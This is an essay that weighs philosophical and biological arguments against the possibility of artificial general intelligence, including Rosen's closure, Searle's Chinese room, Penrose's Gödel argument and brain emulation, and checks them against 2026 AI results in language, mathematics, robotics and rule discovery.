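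The dispute continues in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, where Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) object that Mossio and colleagues' model doesn't represent Rosen's scheme accurately. They also point out that Rosen required a simulation to finish in a finite number of steps, whereas Mossio and colleagues allow computations that never finish. They argue that if every computation has to stop, proving that a system has closed its loop runs into the halting problem, and Rosen was right.

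Mossio and colleagues had already addressed the point about finishing, noting that the standard theory of computation includes programs that never stop and couldn't do without them. An operating system is supposed to run until somebody switches it off, and that doesn't make it uncomputable. Rubin and colleagues themselves say that organisms are better understood as processes that keep running than as calculations with a final answer. The halting problem rules out only a single method that can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. People can often prove that a particular program stops, or that it does what they want.

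Others have criticised different parts of Rosen's argument. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that closure doesn't follow from his mathematical construction, so biologists should treat it as a hypothesis to test. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that the argument assumes a model of a living system can leave out how the system changes over time and what it is made of. Those assumptions are hard to reconcile with the view that life is special because organisms are physical and changing. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, say it is uncontroversial that organisms make their own catalysts, and that the dispute is over whether this makes organisms impossible to simulate.

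Mossio and colleagues concede two points to Rosen. No computer builds its own processor, so a program that models closure isn't itself closed. A full model of life may also still be uncomputable, though they think the reason would be something other than closure, such as chemistry too sensitive for any digital approximation to reproduce.

#### What if Rosen was right?

Even if Rosen was right, AGI would probably still be possible. Roli and colleagues take him to mean that every model of an organism will miss some of its possible behaviour, not that computers can't simulate organisms at all. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But mathematicians still use number theory without trouble, they add, because such truths are "exceedingly rare in practice". If the behaviour that computer models of people miss is just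 as rare, a machine based on such a model could still match people at nearly every cognitive task.

Rubin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people make when they say closure is non-computable: that no algorithm can generate the system's behaviour, that no formal theory can describe the system completely, and that treating the system as an information processor fails to explain it. Only the first would directly limit what a machine could do. But Rubin and colleagues say they use "non-computable" to mean that an algorithm can't fully describe how an organism produces the conditions for its own existence, not that simulation is impossible.

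Their discussion of proteins shows that this may limit performance very little. They hold that the way a protein folds is "essentially non-syntactic (non-algorithmic)". Yet Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many proteins well enough for biologists to rely on its predictions. As Rubin and colleagues point out, these predictions are statistical approximations that depend on shapes measured in laboratories, but an AGI could also rely on approximations learned from data.

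### Bodies and needs

The claim that intelligence requires a body is separate from the claim that it requires self-making. If intelligence required only a body with sensors and limbs, engineers could supply one. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2008) traces an embodied approach to AI back to the late 1980s, when the roboticist Rodney Brooks began to emphasise robots that interact directly with their surroundings.

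Enactivists hold that minds arise from the "precarious self-creating, self-sustaining, adaptive activities of living creatures", in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their view, things have meaning for an organism because it has to act to stay alive. *Conscious enactive computation* (2018) reports a related distinction between two kinds of autonomy. A dishwasher on a timer controls its own behaviour, but only a living thing also builds and maintains itself. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that giving a program a robot body doesn't make it conscious, since they think consciousness depends on metabolism, but this is a claim about experience rather than ability.

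Designers can give a robot something like needs. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge suggest using empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it will sense later. A robot with a flat battery can't affect anything, so a robot that tries to keep its empowerment high has a reason to recharge before the battery runs out. It also has a reason to avoid damage and places where it might get stuck, even if nobody has listed any of these dangers for it.

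Enactivists could object that the designers still chose the quantity and built the robot. Rubin and colleagues make a similar argument about language models that act as agents. These systems can remember past conversations, use tools and adjust to the results, which resembles closure in some respects. But they still depend on people for their objectives, training, computers and electricity, and they regenerate none of these.

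An artificial system could come closer to closure than that. A robot could make its own spare parts, and a group of robots could run the factory that builds them. Jaeger thinks a machine that truly produced its own hardware would need far more flexible materials than engineers have now, as well as a new kind of computer. These requirements are reasons to expect that building one would be difficult, but they don't show that it's impossible. Roli and colleagues say that people might avoid the limits of algorithms by building robots from living cells, and Rubin and colleagues discuss attempts to make simple artificial cells.

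It isn't clear why self-making should be the key to general intelligence. A bacterium makes itself as fully as a person does, so self-making can't explain why people can do algebra and bacteria can't. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as what brains can learn. The question is then whether a machine can have that without being alive.

### Having goals and achieving them

Jaeger's argument and the argument from affordances both rely on the premise that a general intelligence must have goals of its own. Having one's own goals is different from being able to achieve goals. A lawyer who takes a case adopts her client's goal, and how well she argues doesn't depend on who decided to sue.

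A defender of the premise could say that broad tasks require more than this. Someone told to run a hospital well has to notice problems that nobody has mentioned and decide which to deal with first. A machine that could only follow precise instructions would be bad at the job. But the goals a hospital manager sets along the way are means to the goal she was given, and she can judge them by whether they serve it. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can choose among tasks without direct human intervention. People can test whether algorithms can choose well enough to run a hospital.

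People who want a useful machine may not want it to have its own goals. Roli and colleagues say that an AGI that chose its own goals might be impossible to control, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

They also consider the objection that nobody may be able to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent, in which case their argument "may be of no practical importance". They mention a dot of red light in a San Francisco museum that darts away whenever a visitor tries to touch it. It seems to want to escape, but only a simple feedback mechanism controls it. They deny that they have likewise mistaken mechanism for agency in organisms, because their account of agency also explains how living things maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason to think organisms have a kind of agency that algorithms lack. But if no test could distinguish the two, the algorithm would do as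 well as the organism at every cognitive task anyone could set.

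## The argument that intelligence depends on biological material

John Searle was willing to suppose that a program could pass any test of behaviour, but denied that it would understand anything. He argued that the biology of the brain produces the mind, and that a program lacks that biology however well it performs.

### The Chinese room

By 1980 some AI researchers believed that a computer with the right program would literally understand what it read. A program from Yale answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant, it could infer that he hadn't eaten it.

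Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are stories and questions, and the ones he passes out are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

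The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. Perhaps the whole room understands Chinese, much as a Chinese speaker understands it even though none of her neurons do. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This isn't decisive, because people can carry out a process without knowing what it achieves. Someone who memorised a chess program as a set of rules for shuffling numbers could beat a grandmaster without knowing that he was playing chess. The story also makes the work sound manageable. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word it produces. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need over 6,000 years per word, so intuitions about what would happen in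 the room are hard to trust.

Other critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagines the simulation built from water pipes. A man turns valves according to a rule book, each connection between pipes stands for a synapse, and Chinese answers come out. Searle thinks neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the simulation reproduces the pattern of the brain's activity but lacks its "causal powers", meaning its ability to produce thoughts that are about something. He doesn't identify the features of the brain that give it these powers.

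Searle's answer to whether a machine could think is "obviously, yes", because people are machines, though he is sometimes taken to have argued that machines can't think. He says that an artefact with nerve cells enough like ours could think, and that one with a different chemistry might. Whether it could is a question for experiment, he says, like whether anything could photosynthesise without chlorophyll's chemistry. He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He had no real objection when critics said that engineers might one day build devices with the brain's causal powers, though he thought this made the original claim about programs trivial.

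Searle also accepts that a system can have human abilities in some area without understanding anything, and gives his desk adding machine as an example. The room is another, since its answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The story can't show that an AGI defined by performance is impossible, because it assumes that a program can perform this well.

### Which simulations produce the real thing?

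Searle points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a fire to burn down the neighbourhood, or tries to get milk by simulating lactation. He asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to actually understand.

But some simulations produce the real thing. A comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds and that people can play real games on a simulated Atari console. A program that simulates a chess player makes real moves, and Rapaport's simulated mathematician can print a real proof.

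A simulation of a process can be a real instance of it when all that matters is getting the right outputs from the inputs, but not when the process also requires particular materials or physical effects. A computer that simulates addition is really adding, because addition only requires the correct sum. A simulated storm is not a storm because it doesn't move air and water, and simulated digestion is not digestion because it doesn't break down food.

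Some jobs require both computation and a particular substance. An artificial pancreas for people with diabetes has a sensor that measures blood sugar, a program that calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump that delivers it. The program really does regulate blood sugar, as a pancreas does, but it can't make insulin by computing, so someone has to fill the pump.

Problem solving is mostly like arithmetic, in that a computer's answer is as real as a person's. If a program finds the shortest route between two warehouses, a driver who follows it saves petrol. Conversation, planning and diagnosis also produce words or decisions, which a computer can supply. A cook or a surgeon needs hands as well, so an artificial one would need a robot body, just as the artificial pancreas needs a pump. Speed can matter too, since a simulated driver must decide to brake in time to avoid a collision.

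Searle would object that a computer doesn't really solve problems. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer prints "4" without knowing that "4" means four, and only the people who use it give the symbols a meaning. He may be right about the symbols, but some of a program's results don't depend on anyone interpreting them. When a program in a car detects a child in the road and applies the brakes, the car stops whether or not the program's symbols mean anything. If understanding is more than such abilities, a computer could solve problems but only simulate understanding, just as it can do arithmetic but only simulate digestion.

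### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A clock can work by a pendulum, a quartz crystal or the Sun's shadow. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that, similarly, creatures made of quite different materials could be in the same mental state. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. It doesn't imply that every material would work, and Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that some may not.

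One argument that silicon can support intelligence is based on a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons would have. Eventually her whole brain is silicon, but she behaves as before because every part still responds the same way. Chalmers and others have used this thought experiment to argue that she would also stay conscious, because it seems strange that her experience could fade while she went on describing it as vividly as ever.

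The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, her experience would change as the chips went in, even if she never noticed. But his objection doesn't help someone who makes the same claim about *intelligence*. If she can still do her job, argue and learn Spanish, she is as intelligent as before by any test of performance, so a defender of that claim has to deny that the chips could exist.

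Some philosophers deny, or at least doubt, that silicon parts could replace neurons without changing a person's behaviour. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that silicon parts would inevitably work differently from living ones, so the behaviour would change too. Seth reports several examples, including one from Rosa Cao about nitric oxide, which neurons use as one of their signals. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would need to detect it at an enormous number of places. A 2023 study also suggests that some neurons fire partly to send signals and partly to prevent a build-up of chemicals that would damage them. Cao thinks that evolution has left brains full of such dependencies on their biological material, many of them accidental, and that together they probably rule out silicon replacements.

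These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could swap neurons for chips one at a time, but weaker reasons to doubt that silicon could do what brains do. A chip has no damaging chemicals to clear, so it doesn't need pulses that do only that. If other neurons have come to rely on those pulses, the chip can send them anyway. A simulation of the whole brain doesn't need a nitric oxide detector at every point, because it can calculate how the gas spreads, though this takes more computation, perhaps a great deal more.

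An artificial replacement can also preserve a useful ability without being exact. A cochlear implant uses about 20 electrodes to do the work of thousands of damaged sensory cells in the ear. The sound is much cruder than in natural hearing, but many users can follow a conversation. The inner ear is far simpler than the cortex, so this is only modest evidence about replacing brain tissue.

Seth describes work from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some of the circuits depended on their exact position relative to the chip's power supply, and others worked only near a certain room temperature. Like brains, they had come to rely on incidental properties of their material. But an engineer can design a circuit that does the same job, such as telling two tones apart, on any suitable chip at any ordinary room temperature. So a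 solution found by search can depend on its material even if the problem has other solutions that don't.

Seth also discusses an argument about energy that draws on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "mortal computation". Digital computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0, so that a program gives the same result on any machine. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't do this, so whatever a brain computes may be inseparable from that particular brain. Even then, a digital imitation might be inexact and use a lot of energy but still reach equally good answers.

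Seth himself says that these considerations challenge the assumption that silicon will do, and don't disprove it.

### Do biological views of consciousness extend to intelligence?

Seth's case for tying consciousness to life starts from the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Some of these predictions concern the body's own state, such as its blood pressure, and serve to keep the body alive. He thinks emotions are the experience of this regulation, and that other experiences may be built on it. The regulation extends to individual cells, since each neuron also has to maintain itself (the autopoiesis that Jaeger emphasises). So the brain may have no program that is separate from its living material.

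Seth thinks AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path. He doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, though, and thinks it becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. He told *Nautilus* that he doesn't think simulating a brain on today's computers would create a conscious system, but that he might be wrong. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, engineers might be able to build them into something that isn't alive.

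Seth is much less restrictive about intelligence. He thinks intelligence is about what a system can do, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be real intelligence. But he suggests that some forms of intelligence could be distinctively biological, because they depend on processes that a computer can only approximate. He also allows that some forms might require consciousness.

According to Seth, the biologist Michael Levin thinks the active nature of living material gives it access to kinds of competence that other materials may never reach. This extends the biological view to intelligence. To turn it into an argument against AGI, Levin would need to identify cognitive tasks that require this competence and show that no machine can do them by other means.

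Seth's 2026 essay and his article with Block and Tononi make claims only about consciousness, and don't extend them to intelligence.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

Lucas and Penrose make a more direct claim about ability. They argue that human mathematicians can do something that no computer can.

Their argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and construct a sentence, *G*, that is true exactly when the system can't prove it. If the system proved *G*, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving the opposite of *G*. A consistent system can't prove both, so it can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore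 true.

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue that minds aren't machines:

1. Suppose a certain machine can prove everything that I can. Its proofs then belong to some formal system, *F*.
2. If *F* is consistent, the machine can't prove *F*'s Gödel sentence, *G*.
3. I can see that *G* is true.
4. Therefore, I can do something that the machine can't.

Lucas could repeat this for any proposed machine. Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce.

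The standard reply, which Putnam made even before Lucas published, is that the third step assumes too much. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and the machine can prove that too. To assert *G* itself, I have to know that *F* is consistent. That may be easy if *F* is a short list of familiar axioms, but here *F* has to cover everything a human mind can prove, and a description of it might be as long as a description of the brain. I might have no idea whether it is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if I am such a system, I can't prove mine.

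People are often wrong about whether axioms are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years basing arithmetic on axioms he thought were plainly true, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that they led to a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they can establish in principle. But it is hard to know what an idealised mathematician who never errs could tell us about real ones. Real mathematicians will only ever prove a finite number of theorems, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it.

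Penrose's 1994 book also contains a subtler version. Suppose that I am *F*, and that I know my methods of proof never lead to falsehoods. Then I can also trust *F* together with the supposition that I am *F*. This larger system has its own Gödel sentence. I can see that the sentence is true, but I shouldn't be able to prove it if I am *F*. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem lies in the premise that I know my methods are sound. That premise seems to cause a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction need not count against the idea that I am a machine.

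Being unable to prove a particular sentence doesn't make someone unintelligent. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. A machine also doesn't have to limit itself to what it can prove. Turing remarked in 1947 that a machine can't be both infallible and intelligent. A machine that guesses, tests its guesses and sometimes makes mistakes can believe a Gödel sentence for the same sort of reasons people do.

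Even if Penrose is right that human intelligence depends on a non-computable process, engineers might be able to use that process too, as Chalmers points out. Penrose wrote in 1994 that he wasn't claiming that a genuinely intelligent device is impossible to build, only that it couldn't work purely by computation. He suggests that the process happens when quantum states collapse inside microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes in cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would break down in about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds, far too quickly to affect a neuron's firing, though Penrose's collaborators dispute Tegmark's assumptions.

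### Copying a whole brain

If the brain is a physical system, one way to make an AGI would be to copy one. Chalmers used this idea for his main argument that human-level AI is coming:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

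Chalmers uses "emulating the brain" to mean simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Searle accepts the first premise. He could also accept the third, since it is only about behaviour, but he would deny that the result understood anything. Landgrebe and Smith reject the second because they think nobody can model a brain. However, to show only that AGI is possible in principle, it would be enough for brain emulation to be possible in principle.

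#### What a copy would require

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom worked out what emulating a brain would require. People would have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a model, and run the model with a body and surroundings to interact with. They assumed that details below some level make no relevant difference, so the model would not have to track every atom.

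The computing power needed depends on where that level is. They estimated that running a human brain in real time would take about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS if simple models of neurons are enough, and 10<sup>22</sup> if the electrical activity along each neuron's branches matters. If the model also has to include the chemistry of metabolism, the figure is about 10<sup>25</sup>, or ten million times the speed of a leading supercomputer. So if Cao is right about how closely signalling and metabolism are connected, emulation could require vastly more computing power, but it would be impossible in principle only if the relevant processes were uncomputable.

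*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the progress since then. It illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

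Getting data on neurons and their connections is now a bigger obstacle to emulating a human brain than computing power. The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory. Mapping a neuron and its connections costs roughly $100 in a young zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the first roundworm map. At $100 each, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion. In the largest piece of human brain mapped in this detail, a cubic millimetre, people had fully checked only 104 neurons.

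A wiring map also doesn't show how the neurons behave, so researchers need recordings of their activity. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half the neurons in the roundworm.

#### Worms, flies and mice

| Animal | Neurons | Largest or most complete model | What it reproduced |
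|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | 136 detailed neurons and a body (2024) | zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | over 125,000 simple neurons (2024) | parts of the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | almost 10 million detailed neurons of the cortex (2025) | activity at rest |

The roundworm model BAAIWorm has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that its makers could check only five of its neuron models against electrical recordings. The makers adjusted the connections until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. Unlike real worms, the model doesn't yet learn, sleep or search for a mate.

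Part of the difficulty is that a worm's neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that travel outside the synapses. In one experiment, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Because of these chemicals, the signals often differed from what the wiring map predicted. No model of the worm includes neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry many of the signals sent outside the synapses. This supports Cao's point that there is more to a brain than its wiring. But as many as 40% to 50% of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age, which suggests that a working worm doesn't need one exact wiring pattern.

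The fruit fly model is much cruder but covers nearly the whole brain. Philip Shiu and his colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses in the wiring map by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

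In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected this model to a virtual body, which walked, groomed and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon hadn't released the new part, the link between brain and body. That link matters because a well-trained controller could produce convincing movements without much help from the brain model.

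The same problem affects videos of virtual flies playing computer games, which people posted in September, within days of researchers publishing a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map as the largest so far, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations he could check didn't really use the fly's own circuits to get from sensation to movement. The fly in a rhythm game, for example, had learned one track and couldn't play others.

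The mouse model is impressive mainly for its size. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a simulated mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its makers built it from databases of mouse cells and connections rather than copying a particular mouse, and they have shown it only at rest. It demonstrates that a computer can run a detailed model of this size, but not that the model can do anything a mouse does.

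#### What would success or failure show?

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a demanding test for a simulated worm. It should respond as a real worm would when somebody pokes it or shines a light on it, and its behaviour should not become less realistic over time. No existing model comes close to reproducing a worm's full range of behaviour.

If an emulation of a human brain on ordinary chips could do everything the original brain could, it would show that human intelligence doesn't depend on biological material. It would also show that whatever produces that intelligence can be computed, at least closely enough to reproduce the brain's abilities. Searle could still deny that the emulation understood anything, and Seth could still deny that it felt anything.

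The fly model is a small step in that direction. Its neurons have no metabolism and are all alike, yet it made correct predictions about real neurons. Some of what a fly's brain does must therefore depend mostly on its wiring. But according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, most models of this kind have so far predicted simple functions that researchers already understood.

The failure to simulate the roundworm after decades of trying is harder to interpret, because the models still lack so much data that they should be expected to fail even if computers can do everything living cells do. In one study, recordings from 284 worms were enough to predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

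A failure to reproduce a worm's behaviour would be stronger evidence for this argument if researchers had first measured the worm's wiring, chemistry and activity thoroughly and put all of it into the model. They might still have missed some finer detail, or the worm might depend on a process that no computer can approximate. Even in the second case, they would have learned only that simulating a nervous system, which is one way of making an artificial mind, doesn't work on a computer.

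## What machines can do now, tested against the arguments

AI companies don't build their models by copying nervous systems, so slow progress in copying a worm's hasn't held them back. Some people who think AGI is impossible also said or implied that machines would never do certain things. By December 2026 there was enough evidence to check several of these predictions.

### Mastering language

Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, in a passage of their book that Rapaport quotes. When the book came out in 2022, GPT-3 was the best-known language model. In a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022), Smith said that GPT-3's embarrassing errors made even its convincing outputs look like "clever parlor tricks".

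Persuasion is a demanding test of how much has changed, since a persuader has to follow someone's reasons and answer them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions, who are about as skilled with words as people get. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People can be persuasive without being right, so this isn't evidence about every use of language.

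If the way current models converse amounts to mastery, AGI already exists by Landgrebe and Smith's criterion. They would answer that the models don't understand language, but then their criterion can no longer be used to predict how well machines converse. Rapaport asked in 2023 whether a partial model of human conversation might be enough for an AI to converse imperfectly, and it seems to have been enough.

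Smith later made a more specific prediction in a 2025 interview, which Kinsella quotes in *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*. He said that no machine will ever beat people at poker if the game keeps its "visual element", meaning that players can watch one another. His interviewer said that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to make a computer read its opponents.

A machine might win at poker without reading faces, though. Two-player poker has a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, and a program that played close to it beat top professionals in 2017. Such a program also gives its opponent no facial cues. Smith's prediction is more likely to hold with more players, because people could read one another and the program couldn't read them.

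### Mathematical insight

Penrose holds that mathematicians rely on an insight that no computation can reproduce. The Riemann hypothesis is among the hardest possible tests of this claim. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. If they do, mathematicians can estimate very accurately how many prime numbers are below a given number.

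Anthropic says that earlier in 2026 an employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it proved that at least 67.2% of the points lie on the line. The previous best was 41.6%.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the whole hypothesis after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed mathematical arguments. One idea he credits to Claude is how long to make a certain chain of steps in the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026).

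The proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody could check it by reading it. It is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that people have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

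A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so people had to confirm that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms.

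Penrose could point out that finding a proof doesn't require insight, because a computer could try every string of symbols in order, check each one, and eventually reach any proof that exists. But with 100 symbols there are 10<sup>2000</sup> strings of just 1,000 characters, so nobody finds long proofs this way. Claude must have been good at picking out promising steps from a vast number of useless ones, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight.

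He could also credit the insight to Alpöge, who did steer the work. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he admits to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved. Roytburg (2026) reports another case in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, in which an AI model in July resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

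In the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said he didn't yet understand the proof, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said no human did. So if Penrose is right that computers don't understand anything, one of the hardest theorems in mathematics was proved before anyone understood the whole proof.

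Claude's proof doesn't refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, because the proof stays within a formal system and the argument concerns truths that a given system cannot prove. But nearly all of mathematicians' work also stays within a formal system, so if machines lack only the ability Penrose says they lack, they may lack very little that mathematicians use.

### New uses and clumsy hands

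Roli and colleagues say that only organisms can find and exploit new affordances. Psychologists test something close to this with the alternative-uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for an ordinary object. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) gave the task to 256 people and three chatbots, with a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle as the objects. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, but the best human answers matched or beat the chatbots'.

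This is weak evidence against Roli and colleagues. The internet is full of unusual uses for boxes and rope, and since 2022 it has included their own suggestion of opening a coconut with an engine block. Suggesting a use is also easier than making it work. For *MacGyver*, Tian and colleagues (2023) wrote over 1,600 problems that people can solve only by using everyday objects in unusual ways. They found that the language models of the time often proposed physically impossible solutions.

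Robots are a better test because they have to carry out their plans. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how a general language model, GPT-6 Astra, used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and got it right after five attempts. The model chose the arm's exact positions itself, but it had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is far too slow for most work.

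Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a larger test that the firm Artificial Analysis ran in November 2026. Nine language models each wrote code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, while a separate program kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could save instructions for themselves. The researchers then changed the room's layout and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of five dishes in the rack.

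Another test, Robots' Last Exam, uses whole jobs such as making a drink in a café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports that none of the nine models controlling a simulated robot completed any of the 16 jobs. When they controlled free-floating grippers instead, without the limits of a robot's body, the best model completed five.

These failures don't look like the ones Roli and colleagues predicted. The robot in their example can't identify which features of the engine block matter. A model that can't load a dishwasher can presumably identify the rack as the place for dishes, but can't pick them up. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot it controlled squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The models may have learned through practice that palms could do the job of fingers, or the method may have come from text about people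 carrying boxes that way.

Better control software can also help without any change to the model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with improved ones.

The 2022 press release also includes the prediction that nobody can engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. That prediction hasn't clearly failed. These models can write software, which crows can't, but crows are still much better at picking things up and using them.

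### Learning something new

Smith conceded in the press release that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules, but he denied that it can discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment, as people do every day.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest of the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, comes close to testing this. Its small games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many as people on average.

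Astra got that score with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 62.7% with the standard one. Using a harness isn't cheating, since people also solve problems better with a notebook, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on this software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is AGI, because the games are closed and nothing in them happens by chance. So machines can discover rules they haven't been told in closed games, but Smith's claim was about open environments.

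Learning on the job is harder for machines. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so it can learn from experience only by keeping notes or rereading the record so far. The widely reported gains mostly come from replacing one model with another. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. A person would have improved that much by playing, but here newer models replaced older ones.

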